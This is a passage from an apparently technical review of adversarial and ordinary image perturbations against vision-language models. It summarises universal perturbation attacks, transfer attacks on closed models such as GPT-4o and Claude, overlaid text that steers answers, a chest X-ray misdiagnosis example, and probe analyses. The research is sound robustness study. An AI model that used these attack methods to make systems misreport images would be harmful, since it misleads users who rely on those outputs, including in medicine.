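Kim and colleagues' attack, VEV-UAP, optimises one pattern using only the vision encoder, without labels, captions or questions. It adjusts the pattern, within a budget of 16/255, on 200,000 training photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, until certain vectors in the encoder's middle layers point away from their original directions. For LLaVA-1.5, this took 3.19 hours, compared with 20.42 hours for attacks that compute gradients through the whole model.

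Kim and colleagues then added the pattern to 5,000 other ImageNet photographs. Each VLM had to name the main object in a word or phrase and describe the picture in about ten words, so both the label and the caption came from its language model. They used CLIP's text encoder to compare each output with the one for the clean image, and counted it as changed if the similarity fell below 0.9 for labels or 0.7 for captions. Some outputs change even without an attack because the models' replies vary between runs.

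| Model | Encoder | Class answers changed, without → with attack | Captions changed, without → with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, 336 pixels | 9.4% → 96.1% | 9.2% → 95.3% |
| LLaVA | CLIP, 224 pixels | 22.1% → 97.5% | 7.6% → 96.7% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 3.5% → 94.1% | 6.9% → 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 42.5% → 89.9% | 35.0% → 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own | 20.4% → 96.4% | 24.8% → 98.7% |

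These changes substantially altered the facts in the captions. GPT-4o rated how far each caption departed from the facts in the clean caption on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 2.25 to 9.30.

Both tasks used the same images, so the two rates for LLaVA-1.5 imply that between 91.4 and 95.3 per cent of the images changed on both. The overlap would be 91.6 per cent if the changes were independent, so a high overlap is almost no evidence about whether they are correlated.

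Kim and colleagues also tested a weaker disturbance by saving the altered images as JPEG files at quality 90, which is mild compression. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of outputs that changed fell to 49.3 per cent for class answers and 49.1 per cent for captions. They don't report how often both changed for the same image. At these rates, it could be anywhere from 0 to 49.1 per cent of images, and it would be 24.2 per cent if the two changes were independent. The pattern for Qwen2.5-VL remained much more effective after compression, still changing 88.5 per cent of class answers and 94.2 per cent of captions.

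Separating a shared mechanism from image difficulty requires several perturbations per image, and universal perturbations could also help with this. Computing ten patterns for LLaVA-1.5 would take about 32 hours, and a researcher could add each one to all 5,000 photographs.

### Answers that survive the attack

On question answering, the models differed far more. Kim and colleagues used five benchmarks, including MME, which adds up points from several groups of yes-or-no questions. The POPE row below is for the hardest version, in which the absent objects are ones that often appear with the objects in the picture.

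| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 80.0 → 0.3 | 56.6 → 2.1 | 75.6 → 46.8 | 78.8 → 42.8 |
| ScienceQA | 73.4 → 0.7 | 59.5 → 1.7 | 54.3 → 44.6 | 76.0 → 66.3 |
| TextVQA | 61.3 → 0.6 | 50.2 → 2.9 | 32.5 → 26.3 | 59.9 → 43.8 |
| POPE | 85.6 → 50.1 | 58.4 → 50.3 | 82.8 → 61.5 | 82.7 → 53.5 |
| MME | 1521.2 → 10.8 | 747.8 → 23.6 | 1236.7 → 754.5 | 1636.5 → 758.2 |

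Loss of visual information alone cannot explain a score as low as 0.3 on VQAv2. A language model without an image would still get many yes-or-no questions right, and random guessing on ScienceQA's multiple-choice questions would score far above 0.7 per cent. Kim and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA often produced repetitive or meaningless phrases under the attack. The visual vectors had apparently moved so far from anything in training that the language model no longer generated usable text. Labels, captions and answers then fail together, but their errors have no shared content. The POPE scores near 50 are probably a result of the scoring method. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a program that counts every reply without a "no" as "yes" would give meaningless text half marks.

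InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL kept 62 and 54 per cent of their VQAv2 scores, even though at least 94 per cent of their class answers and about 99 per cent of their captions changed. The main reason for this difference can't be that InstructBLIP's Q-Former receives the question and might use it to pick out features that the attack left intact. Qwen2.5-VL's connector does not receive the question, yet that model kept almost as much of its score. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also received the request to name the main object, and the class answers still changed.

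Another possible explanation is that the models guessed answers from the text. This fits ScienceQA, where general knowledge helps and InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL lost only 18 and 13 per cent of their scores. It fits TextVQA less well. Answers about writing in an image are hard to guess, so TextVQA scores should fall most, as they did under VEAttack. But here the two models lost 19 and 27 per cent on TextVQA and 38 and 46 per cent on VQAv2. Some TextVQA set-ups add a machine-made transcript of the writing to the prompt, which would make the answers guessable, and Kim and colleagues don't say whether theirs did. They also didn't run the benchmarks without images, which would show directly how much the models can guess.

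Some visual information probably also got through. On the hardest version of POPE, an object's name is a poor guide to whether it is present, but InstructBLIP still answered 61.5 per cent of questions correctly. Qwen2.5-VL was close to chance, at 53.5 per cent.

The comparison between tasks has two further weaknesses. An attack on captioning succeeded if the caption changed, whereas an attack on question answering succeeded only if the answer became wrong. The images also differed. Kim and colleagues optimised the patterns on ImageNet and tested labels and captions on it, but VQAv2 and POPE use COCO photographs. LLaVA-1.5 failed on both image collections. For the other two models, testing captions of the COCO photographs would show whether the pattern is weaker on those images.

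### Where in the encoder the damage starts

Each layer of the encoder combines information from different patches through a mechanism called attention. For every patch i, the layer computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The similarity between $q_i$ and $k_j$ determines the attention weight $a_{ij}$, and the result for patch i is

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

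Queries and keys control which patches contribute, and values contain what they contribute.

Kim and colleagues optimised a separate universal perturbation against each of these components, in the early, middle or late layers or in all layers together. They then measured the effect at the far end of the model, on the language model's last hidden state. This is the vector h at the final position of the prompt, from which the model computes the probabilities for the first word of its reply. With C for the component under attack and p for the prompt, the measure is

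$$\text{RR} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,p)}\big[\cos\big(h(x+\delta_C,\, p),\; h(x,\, p)\big)\big]$$

The table gives the representation robustness (RR) scores for LLaVA-1.5 with the classification prompt. A score of 1 means the hidden state kept its direction, and a lower score means its direction changed.

| Component under attack | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.958 | 0.884 | 0.757 | 0.968 |
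| Queries | 0.994 | 0.847 | 0.926 | 0.994 |
| Keys | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.995 |
| Values | 0.977 | 0.851 | 0.410 | 0.917 |

The attack on the values in the middle layers stands out for its low score, especially with VQAv2 questions, where it scored 0.398 and the next lowest score was 0.892. Attacking the values in all layers at once had little effect, even though this includes the middle layers. Kim and colleagues suggest that robust components dilute such an attack. The optimiser may also satisfy an averaged objective by changing layers that are easy to change but where changes do little harm.

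Within each model, a lower score usually went with more changed class answers, but the same score could go with different rates of change in different models. At a score of about 0.90, 80 per cent of the class answers changed in Qwen2.5-VL but only 40 per cent in InstructBLIP.

Middle-layer values also stand out much more in LLaVA-1.5 than in the other models. In InstructBLIP, with the classification prompt, the middle-layer queries scored 0.730 and the values 0.733. In Qwen2.5-VL, the middle-layer values scored 0.856 and the late ones 0.865. A universal perturbation that pushed Qwen2.5-VL's final image embedding away from its original direction lowered the model's VQAv2 score to 45.7, almost as far as VEV-UAP did. The same kind of attack on LLaVA-1.5 lowered that model's score only to 72.1.

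These results suggest that in LLaVA-1.5 the error arises midway through the encoder, before the last layers produce the pooled vector and the patch vectors. It then seems to pass through the connector and reach the vector that determines the first word of the reply. If so, the same perturbation should also cause errors in CLIP's zero-shot labels, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

But the RR scores only compare pixel patterns, so they don't show which route through the network causes the errors. A pattern optimised against the middle-layer values also changes the queries, the keys and everything downstream, and any of these changes could be responsible. A direct test would restore the clean values in the middle layers, leave the rest of the computation perturbed, and check whether the answer recovers.

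Visualisations by Kim and colleagues suggest a more specific kind of damage, in which VEV-UAP makes the value vectors of different photographs resemble one another. The same stripes of high and low numbers appear whatever the picture shows. The bottleneck argument would then apply to a whole collection of images. InstructBLIP must have kept some of the image information, given its score on POPE.

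### The same encoder with another language model

VEV-UAP does not use the language model, so a pattern made for one encoder should work on any VLM with that encoder. Kim and colleagues tested this on two VLMs with different language models, InstructBLIP (Vicuna-13B) and MiniGPT-4 (LLaMA2-7B). One pattern made for the EVA-CLIP encoder they share changed 99.1 per cent of InstructBLIP's captions and 97.7 per cent of MiniGPT-4's, so both models' captions changed for at least 96.8 per cent of the photographs.

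MiniGPT-4's replies vary a lot even without an attack, which inflates these figures. A stricter threshold of 0.6 for captions removes much of this noise. At that threshold, 13.8 per cent of MiniGPT-4's captions changed without the attack and 92.5 per cent with it. For class answers, at a threshold of 0.8, the shares were 24.4 and 63.1 per cent.

Damage to a shared encoder thus affects two different language models. However, both vision-language models also use a Q-Former that descends from BLIP-2. The paper's other pair, LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, is weaker evidence because both use CLIP's 336-pixel encoder and Vicuna-13B in the question-answering tests, so they differ mainly in their connectors and training.

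### Patterns for many encoders

Kim and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each encoder and did not test one encoder's pattern on another. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a single pattern that works on encoders that weren't used to compute it. They limited the perturbation to 12/255 and used collections of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP-type encoders as surrogates.

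Computing gradients through all 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer selects a few at a time. In the untargeted version, the loss $R_i$ for encoder i is a running average of the cosine between its embeddings of clean and perturbed images. A high $R_i$ means that the pattern hardly affects that encoder yet. The attack selects the encoders with the highest values of

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

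where $n_i$ is how often it has selected encoder i and n is the total number of selections. After 100 selections, an encoder selected 10 times gets a bonus of 0.96 and one selected 40 times a bonus of 0.48. The search therefore concentrates on encoders that resist the pattern and keeps returning to neglected ones.

Huang and colleagues report that a single pattern lowers performance on zero-shot classification, retrieval, captioning and question answering, across datasets and models. It transfers better when the attack uses more surrogates. The attack changes only the embeddings that CLIP compares with texts, yet it also affects captions and answers from large VLMs. This fits the finding in *VEAttack* that an attack on CLIP's class token also ruins captions. Each task's success rate is an average over several target models, so the results don't show whether the tasks fail on the same images.

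### Why attacks on one encoder transfer poorly

A perturbation made with a single surrogate transfers much less well to a different encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions for transfer. The perturbation must first disturb the target's encoder, which may have a different architecture and training data. That disturbance must then pass through the connector and the language model and change the output.

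Researchers optimised image-specific perturbations on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, with a stated budget of 8/255, and used other VLMs to caption the perturbed images. A judge model, given the clean photograph, assessed whether each caption was still a reasonable description. The table gives the share of captions that failed under an earlier attack, VT-Attack, and under the researchers' own, GDA.

| Target model | Target's encoder | VT-Attack | GDA |
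|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 for larger images | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its own | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Changing the surrogate had a similar effect. GDA's rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 55.4 per cent with ViT-L/14 to 36.6 with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2 with SigLIP (also trained on images and texts) and 19.6 with DINOv2 (trained on images alone). These rates include captions that would have failed without an attack, so the figure for DINOv2 may reflect very little transfer.

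Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in which parts of an image matter to each model. They selected the 20% of patches most important to each model and measured the overlap between models as intersection over union. The overlap was 0.112 between LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP's ViT-L/14, and 0.109 between LLaVA-1.5 and the smaller CLIP encoder. Both values are close to the 0.11 or so expected by chance for two random selections of that size.

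That finding doesn't explain the transfer results. The overlap with LLaVA-1.5 was practically the same for the two CLIP encoders, but the attack from ViT-L/14 succeeded one and a half times as often as the attack from the other. Similarity between encoders seems to matter more than overlap in important regions.

To improve transfer, GDA concentrates on regions that match a caption of the image. It finds them with Grad-ECLIP, which estimates how much each patch contributes to CLIP's match between image and text. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these regions matter by masking them, and captions lost more of their content words than when random patches were masked.

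However, GDA's advantage over VT-Attack comes largely from a looser budget. GDA treats 8/255 as the average change allowed across the image. It gives every pixel 20 per cent of this allowance and gives the rest to the regions that match the caption. If those regions covered a fifth of the image and shared the rest evenly, each of their pixels could change by about 34 steps out of 255. With the same limit for every pixel, GDA's rate falls to 31.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and 48.8 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, close to VT-Attack's 31.4 and 46.0.

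The three tasks in this study used different image collections, so joint failures cannot be counted from the results. One of the weaker attacks raised GPT-4o's error rate from 2.2 to 9.6 per cent in classification and from 19.4 to 38.0 per cent on TextVQA, which asks questions about writing in images. GDA raised the classification rate much further, to 32.0 per cent, but the TextVQA rate only to 43.0 per cent. Much of the damage on TextVQA may therefore occur because any disturbance can make small letters hard to read. A test with unoptimised noise would show how much.

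### Transfer to closed models

GDA with a single surrogate caused only 16.6 per cent of captions to fail for GPT-4o and 12.4 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the attack on three CLIP encoders at once and on randomly transformed copies of each image, the rates rose to 80.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 66.8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rate for the newer GPT-5.4 was 81.7 per cent. With the same additions, VT-Attack reached 64.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 58.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 63.7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

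So separately trained encoders may still share weaknesses even when a perturbation optimised on one transfers poorly to the others. Such a perturbation can exploit that encoder's peculiarities, whereas one that must work on several encoders and survive random transformations has to rely more on properties the encoders share. Zhang and colleagues introduced multiple encoders and random transformations together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

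They also applied GDA to 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to choose among four diagnoses. It misdiagnosed 61, but without the error rate on clean X-rays, it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused. In one example, the diagnosis changed from lung opacity to COVID-19, and the written findings changed to match, describing patchy opacities typical of COVID-19. The model writes the diagnosis first, then the findings in the same reply. The two could agree because the language model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, even if the image vectors contained nothing that resembles COVID-19.

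Other attacks make closed models report content that the attacker has chosen. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded in 69.2 per cent of attempts against Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent against Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no safer against this attack. In the test by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, none of the 214 captions contained the chosen content.

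The choice of target may explain part of the difference. XSPA pulls CLIP's pooled vector towards texts. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, instead try to reproduce the representation of a real photograph, $x_{tar}$, in M surrogate encoders at once:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{D}_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{tar})\big)$$

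The distance $\mathcal{D}_m$ covers both the global vector and the patch vectors. The attack groups the patch vectors into clusters and matches the clusters of the altered image to those of the target photograph, relaxing the match where a cluster has no good counterpart. It also varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered image during optimisation, so that the perturbation depends less on the peculiarities of one encoder. In Jia and colleagues' printed examples, commercial models asked to describe the image report content from the target photograph. This fits the theoretical expectation that matching a whole real image should produce coherent wrong descriptions more readily than pulling the altered image towards a text vector.

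A single pattern that makes closed models report chosen content for any image is harder to find. According to *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), one obstacle is that a universal pattern can't rely on the details of a particular image to match that image's patches to the target's. The paper's attack selects the patches that can be matched reliably and starts from a pattern trained on many targets. On images not used in the optimisation, it improved on the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 19.9 for Gemini 2.0.

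## Blur, resizing and other ordinary image changes

Most of the damaged images that a VLM receives come from ordinary causes, such as camera shake, resizing by websites and compression by messaging apps, rather than from attacks. These changes also shift the encoder's vectors, but in directions that no one has optimised. Theory suggests that errors in labels, captions and answers can still be linked, because an encoder that amplifies a few directions can produce linked errors even from random noise.

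Four recent studies measured how ordinary image changes affect question answering. They give evidence on whether errors coincide across models, question types and wordings. However, they scored only multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so they can't show whether captions and zero-shot labels fail on the same images.

### Spatial changes do the most harm

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of change to the images of two multiple-choice benchmarks. They applied 42 of these at three severities and the other seven, such as mirroring, either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. On 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, the nine models that answered directly scored about 88 per cent on clean images. The table shows how far their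 scores fell on average.

| Change | Points lost on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Upsampling (a resampling operation), high severity | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion, high severity | 25.3 |
| Upside-down image | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Glass blur, low severity | 8.1 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 |
| Darkening, high severity | 1.6 |

How bad an image looks to people does not reliably predict these losses. Glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, did five times as much harm at its mildest setting as severe darkening did, and it did less harm at higher severities. Strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by only 0.3 points. Saxena and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is the encoder's division of the image into patches. Darkening leaves the relations between neighbouring pixels intact, whereas distortion and resampling give the encoder patches unlike those in its training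 data. They did not test this explanation inside the encoder.

Some of the losses in the table come from the scoring rather than from errors of perception. Inverting the colours turns a red sofa turquoise, and mirroring the image moves the dog's head to the other side. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answer key, so a model that correctly answers "turquoise" gets no credit. Blurring and resampling don't have this problem because they leave the correct answer unchanged.

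High-severity upsampling was the most harmful setting on MMBench for all 11 models, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that most catastrophic failures are systemic rather than specific to one architecture. The models share a list of harmful settings, but they need not fail on the same images. Under high-severity upsampling, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 37.9 per cent of the questions wrongly and Molmo2-8B 45.5 per cent. At these rates, both could be wrong on anywhere from none to 37.9 per cent of the questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 17 per cent.

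Comparing the two benchmarks reveals more about coupling within a model. Saxena and colleagues also ran every model without images. Images added 46.7 points to accuracy on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions. Dividing the accuracy lost to an image change by the gain on the same benchmark gives the share of the image's contribution that the change removes.

| Change at high severity | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
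|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 65.6% | 72.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 53.8% | 73.3% |
| Zoom blur | 24.7% | 77.6% |

Upsampling removed most of the image's contribution on both benchmarks, as expected if it damages the visual vectors broadly. Zoom blur, which smears the picture outwards from its centre, removed a quarter of the contribution on one benchmark and three quarters on the other. The same kind of damage can therefore be minor for one set of questions and severe for another, even with the same models. The benchmarks also use different images, which may explain part of the difference, and the MMMU-Pro percentages are unstable because they are calculated relative to a small gain.

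Longer reasoning did not make up for the damage. On clean MMMU-Pro images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2 per cent when answering directly, and a version trained to reason at length scored 50.0 per cent. High-severity upsampling lowered the scores to 26.3 and 26.9 per cent, removing nearly all of the advantage of longer reasoning. This fits the bottleneck argument.

### Damage also makes some wrong answers right

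In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the probability a model gives each option as well as its final answer. Their test set, Bench-C, contains questions that models answer inconsistently when the image deteriorates. From 4,000 multiple-choice questions, they kept the 1,750 on which three small VLMs all gave varying answers, then chose 849 of these for sensitivity and variety. They tested thirteen other models on these questions under 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. Because the questions were selected for sensitivity, the results describe how models fail on sensitive questions but can't be used to estimate how often they fail in general.

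| Clean image | Corrupted image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Averaged over all corruptions and severities, accuracy fell in every model, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points, although the abstract states that mild corruption can raise it. Corruption corrected two wrong answers for every five correct answers it made wrong, so the net loss of about 7 points includes 12 points of new errors. This is another reason to count joint failures only on images that were answered correctly on every task before corruption. Otherwise, accidental corrections cancel some of the failures.

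To measure damage that leaves the answer unchanged, Sui and colleagues compare confidence with correctness:

$$C = \big|\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer is right}\} - \max_k p_k \,\big|$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of option k, and the indicator is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90 per cent confidence, C is 0.1 for a right answer and 0.9 for a wrong one. If an answer stays right but its confidence falls from 90 to 60 per cent, C rises from 0.1 to 0.4 although accuracy does not change.

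Sui and colleagues warn that stable answers can hide drops in confidence, but the average drop was small. Among answers that stayed right, C rose by 0.019, which means confidence fell by about two percentage points. It may have fallen much more for individual answers.

More surprisingly, C rose by 0.679 for the answers that changed from right to wrong. If b is the confidence in the right answer before corruption and a is the confidence in the wrong answer after it, the rise is a − (1 − b), so a + b = 1.679. Confidence therefore averaged about 84 per cent across the right answers before and the wrong answers after. Many of these models switched from one confident answer to another, so their errors didn't mainly come from near-ties that any small disturbance would have decided. However, the probabilities are uncalibrated, and an answer given with high confidence can still be easy to change.

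### Sensitivity to the image and to the wording

Even changes most people would not notice can have this effect. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. Shifting the image by two pixels changed the answer from "yes" to "no". Across small shifts, the probability of "yes" varied widely instead of staying near one half.

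Researchers made 27 versions of each image. The changes were shifts of up to 16 pixels, slight cropping or padding, rescaling to 90 per cent, rotation by 30 degrees, and the addition of short pieces of red text. They also had a language model reword each question in ten ways. On NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that require different answers, LLaVA-1.5 changed its answer under at least one image change for 23 per cent of the questions, and the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model did so for 52 per cent.

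Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the same questions with both image changes and rewordings, so their results show how often the two kinds of instability occur together. In one tally for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 71 per cent of the answers stayed the same under every image change, 67 per cent under every rewording, and 55 per cent under both. This means 17 per cent were unstable to both, compared with about 10 per cent if the two kinds of instability were independent. These shares give a correlation (φ) of 0.35. They report 0.26, perhaps because they used a graded measure of stability.

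Rewording a question does not change the visual vectors that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder and connector produce, so a shift in those vectors can't explain this link. Small margins are a better explanation, because an answer that barely wins is easy to overturn by changing either the image or the wording. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this by taking the model's confidence into account, which explained about 72 per cent of the information that the two kinds of instability share. They treat the remaining 28 per cent as a sign of a direct connection. A simpler calculation from their published correlations leaves a weaker link, with a partial correlation of about 0.08. Most of the link between image and wording instability therefore seems to arise because some questions are difficult.

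Questions that are unstable in one model also tend to be unstable in others, but the link is weak. For pairs of the five open models, the correlation φ ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, with the highest value between two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5 had correlations of 0.11 to 0.17 with the others. These values provide a baseline for testing whether errors are linked across tasks. If a test of labelling, captioning and question answering on the same blurred images found a φ of 0.15 between caption and answer failures, that would be no higher than the correlation between separately built models answering the same questions. A φ of 0.5 would be harder to attribute to difficult images alone.

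Such a test would also have to vary the questions, because one change to an image can worsen some answers and improve others. When Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote *Answer "No"* on the images, accuracy fell from 73 to 52 per cent on questions whose right answer was "yes" and rose from 81 to 92 per cent on those whose right answer was "no". On questions with options A and B, accuracy changed by no more than one point. The text evidently reached the language model in every case but affected only the answers it was relevant to. An attacker needs no gradients to do this. GPT-4o was especially susceptible: at least one piece of overlaid text changed its answer on 92 per cent of the images, compared with 19 per cent for shifts.

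Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor way to find errors that originate in the image. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined ambiguous images that Qwen2.5-VL had described wrongly. Where the visual vectors pointed clearly to particular words, repeated sampling kept producing the same wrong answer, such as "pouch" for a bag. Slight changes to the image produced alternatives, including "bag". So when the representation strongly favours the wrong content, random variation in the language model does little to correct it. The paper tested only answers, but a caption would probably repeat the error under this condition.

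### Large drift with the same answer

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) measured the representation directly, whereas the studies discussed so far inferred its state from answers. The main experiment used Qwen3-VL-2B and four random sets of 3,500 images from SEEDBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. For 37.6 per cent of the images, at least one of the small changes tested altered the model's answer.

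They also recorded the vectors in the language model's last layer and measured how far each image change moved them. They compared these distances with the average distance between the vectors of unrelated images.

| Change | Answers that changed | Drift, relative to unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Cropping or padding | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Text such as "Answer is X" | 19.2% | 77.7% |

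Overlaid text moved the vectors nineteen times as far as a shift did but changed only three times as many answers. Since four out of five answers stayed the same when text was added, much of this movement probably occurred without changing the answer, although the averages don't separate cases where the answer changed from cases where it didn't. This agrees with the geometry of margins, in which a change of answer depends on the direction a vector moves as well as the distance.

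The paper's introduction states that most of the changes cause drift comparable to the distance between different images. The table supports this only for overlaid text, since drift stays below 10 per cent for every geometric change. The drift figures are also based on vectors for the words of a freely generated answer, taken at the output end of the language model. Text in the image may change how the model phrases its answer without changing which option it prefers, and this harmless change would still move the vectors a long way.

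One of Wani and colleagues' measurements does concern the encoder's own output. They compare each patch vector $z_{i,j}$ with those of its neighbours in the grid and add up the squared differences, a quantity known as the Dirichlet energy:

$$E(Z) = \sum_{(i,j)\sim(i',j')} \lVert z_{i,j} - z_{i',j'} \rVert^2$$

A rise in the energy means neighbouring patches have become less alike, and a fall means they have become more alike. Rotation changed the energy most (by −72.7 on average), followed by overlaid text (−33.9) and shifts (+10.3), with a wide spread in each case. The changes were larger when the answer flipped. The ranking by energy differs from the one in the table. Rotation disturbed the encoder's output more than text did, but text caused far more drift at the end of the language model. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, and a small final drift doesn't prove that the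 encoder was undisturbed.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared image changes that altered an answer with changes that didn't, measuring how far each moved the activations in each layer of the network. Those that altered the answer moved the activations further at every layer, but the gap narrowed towards the final layers. If this holds for other tasks, measurements in the earlier layers may separate harmful changes from harmless ones better than measurements at the output.

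The same damage can help one task and harm another. On POPE, Wani and colleagues found that the model reported absent objects less often when the images were altered. It answered "no" to nearly every question when given a blank image, and degraded images also shifted its answers toward "no". If blur hides a dog on a sofa, the model may wrongly answer that there is no dog and correctly answer that there is no cat. A test set that asks only about absent objects will then make the blur seem to have improved the model, even though its caption may now omit the dog.

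### Pairs of images with nearly the same vector

Some errors occur without any change to the image. For *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues built the MMVP benchmark from pairs of pictures that differ visibly but that CLIP encodes almost identically. If the encoder gave exactly the same vectors to two photographs of the dog on the sofa, one with its head to the left and one with its head to the right, the caption and the answer would both miss that difference. Tong and colleagues therefore attributed many basic errors of VLMs to the encoder.

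A high similarity between CLIP's pooled vectors means only that the zero-shot classifier will have difficulty distinguishing the pictures. The patch vectors used to generate captions and answers may still differ in the relevant places. Establishing that the encoder caused an error requires checking each stage of the model for the missing information.

### Where the information is lost

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (*Response Wide Shut?*, 2025) did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the vectors at one point in a network. If a probe can identify the dog's breed from the encoder's output, the encoder has preserved that information. The team trained probes on the output of the encoder, the connector and the language model, then compared their accuracy with that of the model's written answers. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on undamaged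 images.

| Task | Encoder | Connector | Language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Counting from one to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

For breeds and species, nearly all of the loss occurs after the connector. Chandhok and colleagues therefore dispute the view that the encoder causes it. They suspect that the connector and language model had too little joint training on such distinctions. Only 0.17 per cent of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. In LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, replacing the 7-billion-parameter language model with a 34-billion-parameter one raised the accuracy of written answers on breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 per cent, while the encoder probe's accuracy barely changed, from 90.4 to 91.0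 per cent.

A similar gap appears when CLIP labels images without a language model. A probe on CLIP's image encoder identified 95.0 per cent of the birds, while zero-shot comparison with text identified 71.0 per cent. For counting, the figures were 93.5 and 49.0 per cent. A wrong label therefore does not prove that the image vectors lack the right information.

The comparison favours the probes, however, because they learn from labelled examples of the task itself. They show that the information is there in a simple form, but not that a general language model should be able to use it without similar training. Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels to guard against memorisation.

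Chandhok and colleagues agree with Tong and colleagues that the encoder is weak on spatial relations. Probes classified whether one object was above, below, left or right of another with 47.5 per cent accuracy on CLIP's encoder and 50.4 per cent on BLIP-2's, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But the probes receive the average of all the patch vectors, and averaging removes much of the evidence about where things are. In some of the paper's examples, the model's written answer gives the correct relation while the probes give the wrong one. Either the model guessed correctly by luck or the encoder supplied information that the probes missed, so the low scores may understate what the encoder preserves.

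How far errors spread should depend on where the detail is lost. If the encoder drops it, no task can use it, but if the language model fails to use it when answering one question, it may still appear in the caption or in another answer. Encoder probes trained on clean images and tested on blurred ones could show which happens under ordinary image damage. If the probes stayed accurate while the written answers failed, a shared representation would be a poor explanation of the errors.

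### Conflicting outputs for the same image

The probe results also show how much two readouts of one representation can disagree. On unperturbed images of dog breeds, the probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder was right for 91.9 per cent of the images, while the model's written answer was right for 19.9 per cent. If both figures come from the same test images, the probe was right and the written answer wrong on at least 72 per cent of them.

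Conflicts also arise between tasks that people use, not only when a specially trained probe is involved, as in the keyboard and laptop example from *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models*. At least one of those two outputs must be wrong, and the shared representation did not cause the same error in the other.

Agreement between tasks is a limited measure of image damage because a model's outputs can conflict even on clean images. If a model labels a blurred photograph "cat" but answers "dog" when asked what animal it shows, the blur may have caused the conflict, or the outputs may have conflicted before the blur was added. To attribute the conflict to the blur, researchers also need both outputs for the clean photograph.

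## What happens when the encoder is changed

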